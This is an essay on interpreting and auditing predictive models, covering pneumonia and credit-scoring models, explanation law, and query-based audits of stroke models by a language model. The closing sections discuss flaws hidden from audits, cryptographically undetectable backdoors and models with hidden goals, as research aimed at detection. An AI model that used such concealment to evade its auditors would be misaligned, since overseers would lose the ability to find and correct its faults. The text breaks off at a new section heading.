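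The comparison with drugs is a good one, but it sets a higher standard than most models have had to meet. Regulators want trials in which researchers give a drug to some patients and not to others, which measure what happens when doctors use it. The Pittsburgh models' accuracy figures came instead from records of patients whose treatment the models had not influenced. Cooper and colleagues recognized this limitation in 1997, when they called high accuracy a necessary but probably insufficient condition for a useful model and proposed a trial that would give the model to some doctors and not to others.

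Cooper and colleagues cite such a trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a mortality model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. This result is better evidence than any AUC, and it supports London and Shah.

But a trial can miss harm to a small group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trial of that size gives the model to the doctors of half the patients, and that 11% of patients would die without it. Suppose also that the model raises the risk of death from 5% to 20% for a group that makes up 2% of patients. About 17 of them would be in the half with the model, and the model would cause two or three extra deaths among them. That half would also have about 96 other deaths, and chance could easily change that number by nine or ten in either direction. Nobody would notice the harm unless they already had a reason to look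 at that group. The trial's results would also apply only to the treatments and patients of its time.

Researchers also have to decide whether a model is safe enough to try on patients at all, and the Pittsburgh group rejected the neural networks at this stage. Caruana has since made that decision a general rule. In the talk *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95, and said it would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

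Shah's best example suggests that this rule is too strict. Researchers found that a model for predicting hospital deaths relied on signs such as a visit from a priest. Doctors who learn this may stop trusting the model, because a priest's visit doesn't cause death. Shah thinks that would be a mistake if the model is right nine times out of ten, since the prediction is meant to tell staff when to call the family. Calling the family doesn't change the patient's treatment, so the association is all the staff need. This would no longer hold if the hospital used the same prediction to decide who gets intensive care.

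The explanation is still useful here, but for a different reason. Someone usually calls a priest because the staff or family already expect the patient to die. A model that relies on the visit may be very accurate yet give the staff little new information, and it may become less accurate if they start using it earlier in a patient's stay.

Shah also warns that explanations can make people trust a model too much. He describes experiments in which Microsoft researchers asked people to estimate the price of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model, and showed only some of them the model's calculations. When the model made an obvious mistake about an unusual apartment, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, the people who could see the calculations were more likely to go along with it. The Pittsburgh researchers did better with their readable rules, but they were looking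 for mistakes and knew enough medicine to recognise one.

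## Credit scores and the duty to give reasons

A credit score is a prediction, usually of whether a borrower will fall behind on repayments, and lenders use it to decide whom to refuse. In both the United States and the European Union, a person refused credit because of a score has a legal right to some kind of explanation, whereas nobody required the Pittsburgh group to explain its pneumonia predictions to patients. American lenders have worked under their version of the rule for decades, so credit is a good place to look for the drawbacks of having to explain predictions.

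### What American lenders must disclose

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days to tell applicants its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's stay was too short. If a scoring system marks people down for the age of their car, the lender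 must disclose that factor, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

The regulation therefore requires an accurate but not very detailed account of a single decision. A lender doesn't have to use a model that people can interpret, or show that a factor causes people to default.

This duty has survived two recent changes. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 documents at once, and its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* includes a 2022 circular on credit decisions by complex algorithms. The National Consumer Law Center points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the agency did not question the documents' content. The regulation itself stayed in place. Amendments to it took effect on 21 July 2026, but none of the three main changes that the law firm Cooley summarises in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the notice of reasons, so lenders must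 still give reasons in late 2026.

### What European law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

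The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on her case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in her position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company can't use the complexity of the calculation as a reason not to explain it.

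An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over its formula, the value it had assigned to each of the customer's factors, and a year of other scores from the same formula, so that the customer could check its answer. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It said that telling her how far her data would have had to differ for the result to change might be enough. If a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

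The duty fell on Dun & Bradstreet even though the phone company made the final decision. The CJEU had held in an earlier case about the German company SCHUFA that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another business "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover matters such as its accuracy and limitations. Article 86, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the organisation using the system to give the person affected "clear and meaningful explanations" of the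 system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 should matter most when an employee makes the decision after seeing a score.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, it moves the start date for high-risk uses such as credit assessment to 2 December 2027. The delay clearly covers Article 13 but may not cover Article 86. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But it covers only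 high-risk systems, and the rules that define those are in one of the delayed sections, so a refused borrower might be unable to rely on it before December 2027.

| Rule | Who must explain | What they must explain | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The lender | The principal reasons for one refusal | In force |
| GDPR | The company responsible for the automated decision | How it used the person's data to reach the result | In force |
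| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer, to organisations using the system | How to interpret and use the output | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The system's role and the main elements of one decision | Start date uncertain |

None of these rules requires an interpretable model. Regulation B, the GDPR and Article 86 require an account of an individual decision. Article 13 comes closest to regulating the model itself, but a developer could probably comply by attaching a post-hoc explanation to an opaque model. The duty to give reasons will therefore reduce accuracy only if lenders cannot give truthful reasons for an opaque model's decisions and the interpretable models they would have to use instead predict less well.

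### The argument for replacing opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of opaque models are unreliable and that people usually don't need opaque models. She first considers explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate the original. If the imitation were completely faithful, it would be the same as the original, and nobody would need both. The simpler model must therefore misrepresent the original somewhere. If it agrees with a lender's model 90% of the time, it gives a different result for one applicant in ten, and applicants cannot tell whether this happened in their own case.

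Even a substitute model that makes the same predictions may use different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race affected them even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and that race is correlated with both age and criminal history in these data. The linear model could therefore have given weight to race even if COMPAS did not use it, though this doesn't establish that COMPAS is fair. A lender that took its reasons from such a substitute could likewise name a factor its own model had never scored, which Regulation B forbids.

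Rudin goes too far, though, when she writes that explanations "must be wrong". Her argument applies to explanations that imitate a whole model. A lender can instead change one entry in an application, run the model again, and tell the applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The lender has checked this narrow claim exactly, so it is true of the model however opaque the model is. The CJEU suggested that this kind of explanation might be enough. Rudin objects that the smallest change needed to qualify may differ from person to person, and that such a claim does not help anyone combine the model's estimate with information the model lacks. These are good reasons to call the explanation incomplete, but they do not make it false.

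The rest of Rudin's argument concerns accuracy and starts from the Rashomon effect. If the data allow a large set of accurate models that make varied predictions, she thinks the set probably includes one simple enough to read. She argues, without assuming that nature is simple, that limited data are often not enough to distinguish a complicated model from a simpler one that approximates it.

The philosopher Sina Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, gives a definition that makes this claim easier to examine. Let $L(h)$ be the average error of a model $h$, let $h^*$ be the most accurate model available, and let $\varepsilon$ be the extra error people are willing to accept. The set of accurate models is then

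$$H_A = \{h : L(h) \leq L(h^*) + \varepsilon\}.$$

Let $H_I$ be the set of models that count as interpretable. Requiring interpretability lowers accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ only if no model in $H_I$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable accuracy. Fazelpour concludes that it would be a mistake to assume in advance that accuracy will fall. Assuming that it won't would be equally mistaken.

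A large $H_A$ does not guarantee an overlap. An engineer can train the same image-recognition network from a thousand random starting points and get a thousand different networks with similar accuracy, none of which anyone can read. Rudin therefore requires the models' predictions to vary, and even then she concludes only that a simple model is likely to exist. Whether there is an overlap also depends on $\varepsilon$. A lender that decides a million applications would make 10,000 more mistakes if it gave up one percentage point of accuracy.

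The practical response is to look for a simple model before adopting an opaque one. Rudin considers banning opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A later review, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), describes her proposal as requiring the organisation to prove that no such model exists, and predicts that organisations would then rarely, if ever, be able to use opaque models for these decisions. This standard is very demanding, because failing to find such a model does not prove that none exists. Rudin's weaker alternative seems more workable. It would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

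### Evidence from loans

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO, formerly Fair, Isaac, ran a contest on the records of about 10,000 loan applicants. It told entrants to build an opaque model that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead. It sorted the applicant's data into ten groups, calculated a smaller risk score for each, and combined the ten in a final score. The table gives the results reported in a set of slides by Rudin, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*

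| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best opaque model by accuracy (boosted decision trees) | 73% | |
| Best opaque model by AUC (two-layer neural network) | | 0.80 |
| Rudin's additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| IBM's model, six questions | 71.8% | 0.62 |

The additive model did slightly better than the best opaque models on both measures. The differences are too small to show that it was better, since an accuracy of 73% would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points even if all 10,000 applicants were used as test cases. But the results make it unlikely that the additive model was much less accurate. The figures come from a contestant who had an interest in the result, though the judges gave her team a special prize.

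IBM's model, which won first prize, is much less encouraging. Its accuracy was only about one point below that of the best opaque model, but its AUC was far lower, meaning it was much worse at ranking applicants by risk. That might not matter to a lender that only approves or rejects applicants, but one that charges riskier borrowers more needs the ranking. Readable models can therefore differ from each other far more than the best of them differs from an opaque one, and the simplest readable model is not always good enough.

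The contest also shows that a readable model may depend on an unreadable input. One of the 23 inputs in the contest's data was an "external risk estimate", which is itself a prediction. Someone can see exactly how many points the additive model gives for that estimate without knowing how the estimate was calculated.

### Evidence from predictions of rearrest

Rudin's other main example compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a list of three rules. The list predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of the following is true:

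- he is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences
- the person has more than three previous offences

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms on data from Broward County, Florida.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules. It searches for the list that minimises

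$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the penalty for each additional rule. If it is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when that reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out large groups of lists without checking each one. On the Broward County data, it took under a minute to find the best list by this measure and prove that no other list was better. This answers part of the objection to proving that no good simple model exists. Nobody can prove this for every kind of readable model, but an analyst can sometimes prove it for one kind, such as short rule lists.

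The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it without any standard machine-learning method, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if the company published it. The three rules therefore show that courts may be paying for a secret score that is no better than a free one. Showing that complicated machine learning has no advantage requires comparing it directly with interpretable methods. Rudin cites two studies of reoffending that did this, and found that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate.

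In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions matched COMPAS on the Broward County data. The formula was about 67% accurate, and COMPAS about 65%. The records leave out most of what determines whether someone is rearrested, so no model does very well, and a simple one can do about as well as any other.

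Simpler models also leave less room for data-entry errors, an advantage that a test on clean data would miss. Rudin points out that if people type in COMPAS's 137 survey answers with a 1% error rate, about 75% of the surveys will contain at least one mistake. With three entries, the figure would be 3%. The 1% is an assumption, but she reports that one prisoner, Glenn Rodriguez, was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. A person who can redo the calculation by hand is much more likely to catch such a mistake.

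Readable models can also become more accurate, because people can spot mistakes in them and fix them. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included accounting records for cables from as early as the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the results let the team correct errors in the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions considerably more than changing the algorithm did. The most accurate models they found used only a few meaningful inputs.

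### Where the argument is weaker

Rudin limits her claim about equal accuracy mainly to structured data, which she describes as tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as income or missed payments. The results are mixed even for this kind of data. On the second set of Pittsburgh records, the readable rules nearly matched the best neural network, but logistic regression did not.

The opaque models have also improved since the FICO contest, where the best were boosted trees and a small neural network, both from 2018. Researchers have since built *tabular foundation models*, which are neural networks trained in advance on a very large number of tables. An analyst supplies a table of past cases, and the network predicts the outcomes of new ones without further training. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) describes such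 a network, trained on millions of artificial tables, and reports that it beat earlier methods by a wide margin on data sets of up to 10,000 cases. The FICO data set was about that size.

This weakens the inference from 2018, because a readable model that matched boosted trees may not match the newer models. It does not show how much accuracy a lender would give up by using a readable model, since an average over many data sets may combine large gains on some with none on others. If default depends mostly on events that no credit file records, such as a future illness or redundancy, the new models cannot improve predictions much. A lender would have to compare both kinds of model on its own records.

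Images are harder, because a scoring table for single pixels would be useless. Rudin instead proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. The network bases its classification on these comparisons rather than producing them afterwards as an explanation, and Rudin says that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from. But a neural network still computes how similar two heads are, and nobody can read how it does so. If it rated two X-rays as similar because both came from the same hospital, the match would look the same as one based on a shared disease.

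Text has the same difficulty, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it, and a table that assigns points to each word would lose most of that meaning. A model with very many inputs is hard to understand even when each input is meaningful, since people can handle only about seven things at once, according to psychological research that Rudin cites. Thomas Grote and Oliver Buchholz note in *Shaking up the dogma* that the debate has centred on social predictions such as credit and reoffending. They argue that people can often resolve the conflict between accuracy and interpretability in medical imaging and science too, once they specify exactly what a model is for. But Rudin's conclusion is most secure for small tables of noisy social data, which provide her best evidence.

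### One applicant's reasons

We can learn little about whether a model is safe from the reasons a lender gives one person, even when the model is completely readable. Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with four factors, accepts anyone with at least 60 points, and rejects an applicant who scores 55.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
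| Payment history | 22 | 23 | 34 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 9 | 17 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| Recent applications for credit | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Total | 55 | 61 | 78 |

The CFPB accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. If the lender compares the applicant with people who narrowly passed, her biggest shortfall is the eight points for her use of credit. If it compares her with all applicants, her biggest shortfall is the 12 points for payment history. The two methods put different reasons first, although both describe the same scorecard accurately. Even with a readable model, there is no single correct answer to why the lender refused her.

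The kind of explanation the CJEU suggested may be more useful to her. Suppose she is using 80% of her credit limit, and the scorecard gives 17 points to people who use 30%. The lender could tell her that she would have scored 63 and been accepted if she had been using 30%. She can then check the lender's figure for her borrowing and dispute it if it is wrong, or pay off some debt and apply again.

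Now suppose the scorecard has a serious fault. It gives 35 points for payment history to anyone with no late payments on file, including people whose files are blank because the records failed to load. Of the next 10,000 applicants, 200 have blank files. The lender accepts all 200, so they receive no notice of reasons, and 60 of them default. The applicant with 55 points has a complete file, so her notice would be the same without the fault. Every notice the lender sends is accurate, but none reveals the fault.

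Reading the scorecard might not reveal it either, since giving points for no late payments looks sensible. Someone would have to ask how the lender records a missing file, as the researchers in the pneumonia study did when they found heart rates of zero.

Mistakes in the other direction can be even harder to find. If the scorecard is too harsh on some group, the lender refuses its members and never learns that they would have repaid. The lender's accuracy figures come from people it accepted, much as the Pittsburgh figures came from people the hospitals had treated. Refused applicants do receive notices with reasons, and a regulator who collected thousands of them might see that one factor accounted for an unusual number of refusals in one town. But the notices give only the reasons for refusal, so the regulator would still need other evidence to judge whether the applicants were good risks.

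Under Regulation B's "effects test", a lender could be liable for a policy that looked neutral but harmed a protected group, such as people of one race, more than others. Cooley reports that the July 2026 amendments eliminated this test. The regulation still entitles each refused applicant to reasons, but lenders are no longer liable under it for harmful patterns that appear only across many applicants.

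## A blinded audit of clinical models through queries alone

An auditor with black-box access can ask a model for thousands of predictions, including predictions for people who do not exist. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how much an auditor can learn this way. They planted flaws in models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, audit the models. Astra found the flaw in 23 of the 24 flawed models, but it also reported problems in most of its audits of models with no planted flaw.

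### The stroke models and their planted flaws

The patient records are public and come from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people in 36 countries in the 1990s. Liu and Yang used 25 facts that doctors recorded when each patient joined, such as age, blood pressure, drowsiness and which abilities the stroke had damaged. They trained models on the 11,749 patients who joined before April 1995 and tested them on the 7,686 who joined later.

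They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a collection of decision trees, and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up curves and pair charts much as Caruana's readable pneumonia model did. One version of each predicted death within six months, and the other predicted death or dependency on others at six months. All eight models had an AUC of 0.79 on the later patients.

Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model by changing its output.

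| Kind of flaw | Change to the model's log-odds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated group | Subtract 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions | Women who have lost half their field of vision |
| Reversed risk factor | Make a known risk factor lower the risk by as much as it had raised it | Drowsiness |
| Implausible step | Add or subtract 1 for everyone above a cut-off | Age above 78 |

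Subtracting 1 from the log-odds lowers a 40% risk to about 20%. A reversed risk factor is the same kind of error as the asthma rule, but here the researchers knew where it was.

Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions that typically lasted about 16 minutes. It could write code that sent made-up patients to a model and received log-odds, but it had no access to the weights, the patient records or the code that added the flaw. Its instructions did not mention planted flaws and were identical for clean and flawed models of the same kind. A program judged its answers by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed before the first audit. They later checked the code Astra ran in the 96 audits and found no attempt to look inside the tool.

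However, the instructions listed three kinds of problem, which matched the three kinds of planted flaw. Astra was therefore told what kinds of flaw to look for, but not whether there was one.

### Varying one input at a time

Suppose an auditor wants to know how a model uses atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk after a stroke. As with asthma in the pneumonia models, she can enter the same patient with and without the condition and compare the predictions. She repeats this for many patients and averages the differences. For a numeric input such as age, she tries a range of values and plots the average prediction at each one. The resulting curve is called a partial dependence plot.

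An average can hide effects that go in opposite directions. The invented log-odds below come from a model that underestimates the risk of women with vision loss. Without this flaw, the log-odds for these women would be −1.4.

| | No vision loss | Vision loss | Effect of vision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −2.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Women | −1.9 | −2.4 | −0.5 |

If half the patients are women, the average effect of vision loss is zero, and the auditor might conclude that the model doesn't use it. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues simulated this problem in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013). One input strongly raised the outcome in about half the cases and lowered it equally strongly in the rest, so the average curve was almost flat. They recommend drawing a separate curve for each case, which makes the two groups obvious.

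The auditor can also test directly whether sex and vision loss interact. The effect of vision loss is −0.5 in women and +0.5 in men, a difference of −1.0, which is the size of the flaw. If the model added the effects of sex and vision loss, the difference would be zero. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu turned this idea into a general measure of how strongly two inputs interact, and extended it to three inputs. A model with 25 inputs has 300 pairs and 2,300 triples to test.

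Changing one input while holding the others fixed can produce patients who could not exist. *VINE* (2019), a paper on visualising black-box models, criticises partial dependence plots for assuming that inputs are independent. In the stroke records, for example, one input marks a patient as drowsy and another as unconscious. If an auditor selects both, the model still returns a prediction, but it may reveal nothing about how the model treats real patients.

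Liu and Yang let Astra choose the queries. In an earlier test on simulated patients, reported in *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), Astra had devised its own method. It fitted a simple model, in which effects only add up, to the network's outputs for a made-up population, then looked for groups where the network's predictions differed from the simple model's.

### What Astra found and missed

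Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models. Liu and Yang give a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, Astra listed the planted flaw first.

One of the flaws reversed the effect of being unconscious, which changed the predictions for only 1% of patients. A test on real records would have included few unconscious patients, but an auditor who makes up patients can include as many as she likes. All three audits found the flaw.

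The flaw that Astra missed affected far more people, changing the predictions for 18% of patients. It reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are) in the logistic regression for death. But that effect was small, raising the log-odds by an average of 0.29 in the clean model, whereas the other reversed factors had effects of 0.44 to 1.75. One miss is weak evidence, but it suggests that the size of a flaw mattered more for detection than the number of patients it affected.

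A short program that Liu and Yang wrote for comparison also found all 24 flaws through queries alone. They wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas Astra had to rely on its own knowledge of them. A language model would be most useful for finding kinds of flaw that nobody had thought to program a search for. The experiment did not test this ability, because the instructions named the three kinds.

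The results support the earlier suggestion that the Pittsburgh group could have found the asthma rule in their neural networks without being able to read the networks, provided the rule's effect was not too small. But the results come from a single preprint about one language model and one set of records, and Astra's training data may have included published analyses of those records. The planted flaws were also large and simple, whereas a model that learns a flaw from bad data may spread it over many inputs, which would make it harder to recognise.

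### Problems in models without planted flaws

Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models. Its lists averaged 17.3 problems for clean models and 10.0 for flawed ones, so a long list was not a sign of a planted flaw.

A "clean" model here is one in which Liu and Yang had not planted anything. Such a model can still have oddities because it was trained on real records, so they checked each reported problem against the model itself. Of the 1,089 reports they could check across all the audits, 655 failed the check. Most of these described something in the model that was too small to pass, and 79 described something true only for some patients. The other 164, or 15% of the reports they could check, described things the check did not find in the model at all.

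Astra listed the most problems for the explainable boosting machines, which people can read, at 22.5 per audit, compared with 1.5 for the logistic regressions. An explainable boosting machine's curves are made of small steps, and Astra reported many of these steps as implausible.

Checking the reports with a program makes the lists more useful. A hospital that checked only the first problem on each list would have confirmed a problem in at least 68 of the 72 audits of flawed models and in 6 of the 24 audits of clean ones. The check requires more queries but no patient outcomes.

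Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) had similar trouble with healthy models. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, they trained small neural networks to apply four written rules for deciding which radiotherapy requests a physicist should review. They then gave the networks' weights to Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5, which was not allowed to run code. Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. Of five healthy networks, it cleared two unaided and a third only when the researchers forced it to answer. It raised a false alarm about the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. For a hospital deciding whether to use a model, those five results matter more than the 16 successes, because the hospital needs to know when nothing is wrong.

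### What the weights added

In six further audits, Liu and Yang let Astra see the weights of the two clean neural networks. Every audit had to end with a formula that reproduced the model's log-odds as closely as possible. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formulas for these two networks scored 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them.

That comparison can't show whether weights help an auditor find flaws, because neither network had a planted flaw. The weights of the flawed copies would not have helped Astra either, because Liu and Yang had added the flaws to the output and did not change the weights.

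The earlier study on simulated patients is more informative because the network had learned its flaw in training. Liu and Yang trained it on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated their risk. Astra found this group in all three audits with the weights and in all three without them. On a similar network trained on correct records, Astra raised one false alarm in three audits with the weights and none in three without. When Astra had the printed weights but could not run code, it found the group in only two of three audits. Being able to run code made more difference than seeing the weights, although this network had only 209 weights and its flaw involved only three inputs.

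The formulas scored 0.976 on average across all 32 stroke models and typically had 128 terms. A formula may closely match the output of a collection of decision trees even though the trees contain no such formula. It describes how the output depends on the inputs, but querying the model doesn't show how it computes that output.

In the simulated study, Liu and Yang rearranged the internal units of two networks and reversed the signs of half of them. This changed every weight but no output, so no query could distinguish either network from its original version. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives the general rule that queries can establish a property only if any two models with the same output for every input must either both have the property or both lack it. Whether a model relies on age meets this condition, but whether it multiplies or looks up its answers in a table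 does not.

Astra also extracted 601 unexpected relationships from the clean stroke models, but only 11% held in the patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs.

### The arithmetic of rare flaws

Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) proposes black-box access as the minimum, partly because the answers to queries show what the system does. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more. Both can be right, because whether queries are enough depends heavily on how rare the flaw is.

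Suppose a flaw appears only when $k$ yes-or-no inputs all have particular values. Each input has the required value in half of all possible cases, so the flaw covers $1/2^k$ of the input space, however many other inputs the model has. An auditor who sends random queries needs $2^k$ of them on average before one meets the conditions. To be reasonably sure of meeting them she needs more. If a flaw covers a share $\varepsilon$ of the space and she accepts a probability $\delta$ of missing it, she needs about

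$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

queries. For a 5% chance of missing it, that is roughly three times the average.

| Inputs involved ($k$) | Share of the input space | Average number of queries | Queries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 8 | 23 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | About 3,100 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | About 1 million | About 3.1 million |
| 60 | 1 in 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |

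The planted groups in the stroke models involved two or three inputs, which put them at the easy end of this table.

Nusrat and Nusrat ran 21 small networks on about 400,000 requests each in 0.4 seconds, or roughly 21 million predictions a second. At that speed, a million queries take about a twentieth of a second, but trying every combination of 60 inputs would take about 1,700 years. Large models are far slower, and a company that sells predictions may limit or charge for queries.

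An auditor whose query meets the conditions must also recognise that the answer is wrong. Nusrat and Nusrat had four rules that gave the correct decision for every request, so a program could compare the answers. That test separated all the flawed networks in their main experiment from those without flaws. Nobody has rules that give the correct risk of death for a stroke patient. An auditor can instead change one input at a time and look for sudden jumps in the prediction, but if a flaw appears only when 20 inputs have particular values, she will see a jump only if the other 19 already have theirs.

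### What can shorten the search

Each required value that the auditor already knows halves the average number of queries. If she suspects a flaw that affects elderly women with diabetes and can fix those three inputs, a 20-input flaw takes about 131,000 queries on average instead of a million. If she can guess 15 of the values correctly, it takes 32. Knowing which 20 inputs are involved, but not their values, helps much less, because it lets her avoid repeating combinations, which only halves the average.

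It also helps to know the maximum number of inputs a flaw is likely to involve. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page from the US standards agency NIST, one or two factors cause most software failures, and six or fewer cause all or nearly all of them. NIST (2016) reported that no researcher had found a failure involving more than six.

This keeps the search short, because each query tests many combinations at once. A model with 25 yes-or-no inputs has 2,300 sets of three inputs, each with eight possible settings, for a total of 18,400 combinations. About 110 random queries have a more than 99% chance of including them all. Sets of six inputs have over 11 million combinations, but about 1,350 random queries give the same assurance, and carefully designed sets of queries can be smaller. But NIST's figures come from mistakes in conventional software. A neural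 network that learned from data may combine more than six inputs, and someone who wants to hide a flaw can make it depend on as many inputs as they like.

White-box access can reduce an auditor's work far more when the model is readable. In a decision tree, a flaw that depends on 20 conditions may need only 20 splits, and a person who follows that branch will find it. An auditor who can't see the whole tree still benefits from seeing the path each case takes through it. Yadav and colleagues prove that she can then learn whether the tree uses a particular input with a number of queries that grows, at worst, in proportion to the number of nodes. A tree with a single branch of 20 splits has 41 nodes, so she needs dozens of queries, while random testing might need a million.

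A neural network could in principle be just as revealing. For example, a unit might add up 20 yes-or-no inputs, subtract 19, and pass on the result only if it is positive. Its output is then 1 when all 20 inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. An auditor who can only query the unit gets the same output whether 19 inputs are 1 or none are, but an auditor who can look inside sees 20 equal weights and the number −19.

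Nusrat and Nusrat trained three networks to wrongly approve requests that named a missing anatomical structure, but only when the volume to be irradiated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Volumes ranged from 80 to 400, so the window covered one eightieth of the range. An auditor who knew to try different volumes for such requests could have searched the whole range in steps of four with about 80 queries. Without that information, Claude Opus 5.5 found the flaw in one of the three networks when it could choose up to 150 queries. When it read the weights without running code, it found the flaw in one of the other two. The networks had not all learned the flaw as intended, which made it harder to describe. Three networks are also too few to say which method is better.

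*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a dishonest trainer can hide a flaw in some kinds of model that no feasible inspection will find, even with full access to the weights. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) later showed that people can sometimes remove such a flaw, or reduce its effect, without detecting it.

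### Flaws and goals

A flaw is a wrong answer or a set of them. An auditor can confirm one by comparing a model's output with the correct output, without considering the error's consequences. An auditor who suspects a hidden goal also has to consider which outcome the outputs promote when people act on them.

Suppose a hospital admits stroke patients whose predicted risk is high, and its model underestimates the risk of older women. The hospital then admits fewer of them, and more beds stay empty. If the model learned this error from incomplete death records, as the network in the simulated study did, the empty beds are a side effect. Now suppose the hospital decides to concentrate on the patients most likely to recover, and admits those with low predicted risk instead. The same error would now fill beds. A model with the goal of keeping beds empty would have to start overestimating these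 women's risk.

The stroke models could not adjust their errors according to what those errors caused, because none of their 25 inputs carried information about how a hospital would use the score. To test for a goal, an auditor has to vary what the model can learn about the consequences of its output and check whether its errors change in a way that keeps promoting the same outcome. Auditors can do this with language models, which can take in a description of their situation. Researchers have audited some language models that they had deliberately trained to behave in hidden ways.

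## What networks learned from planetary orbits and modular addition

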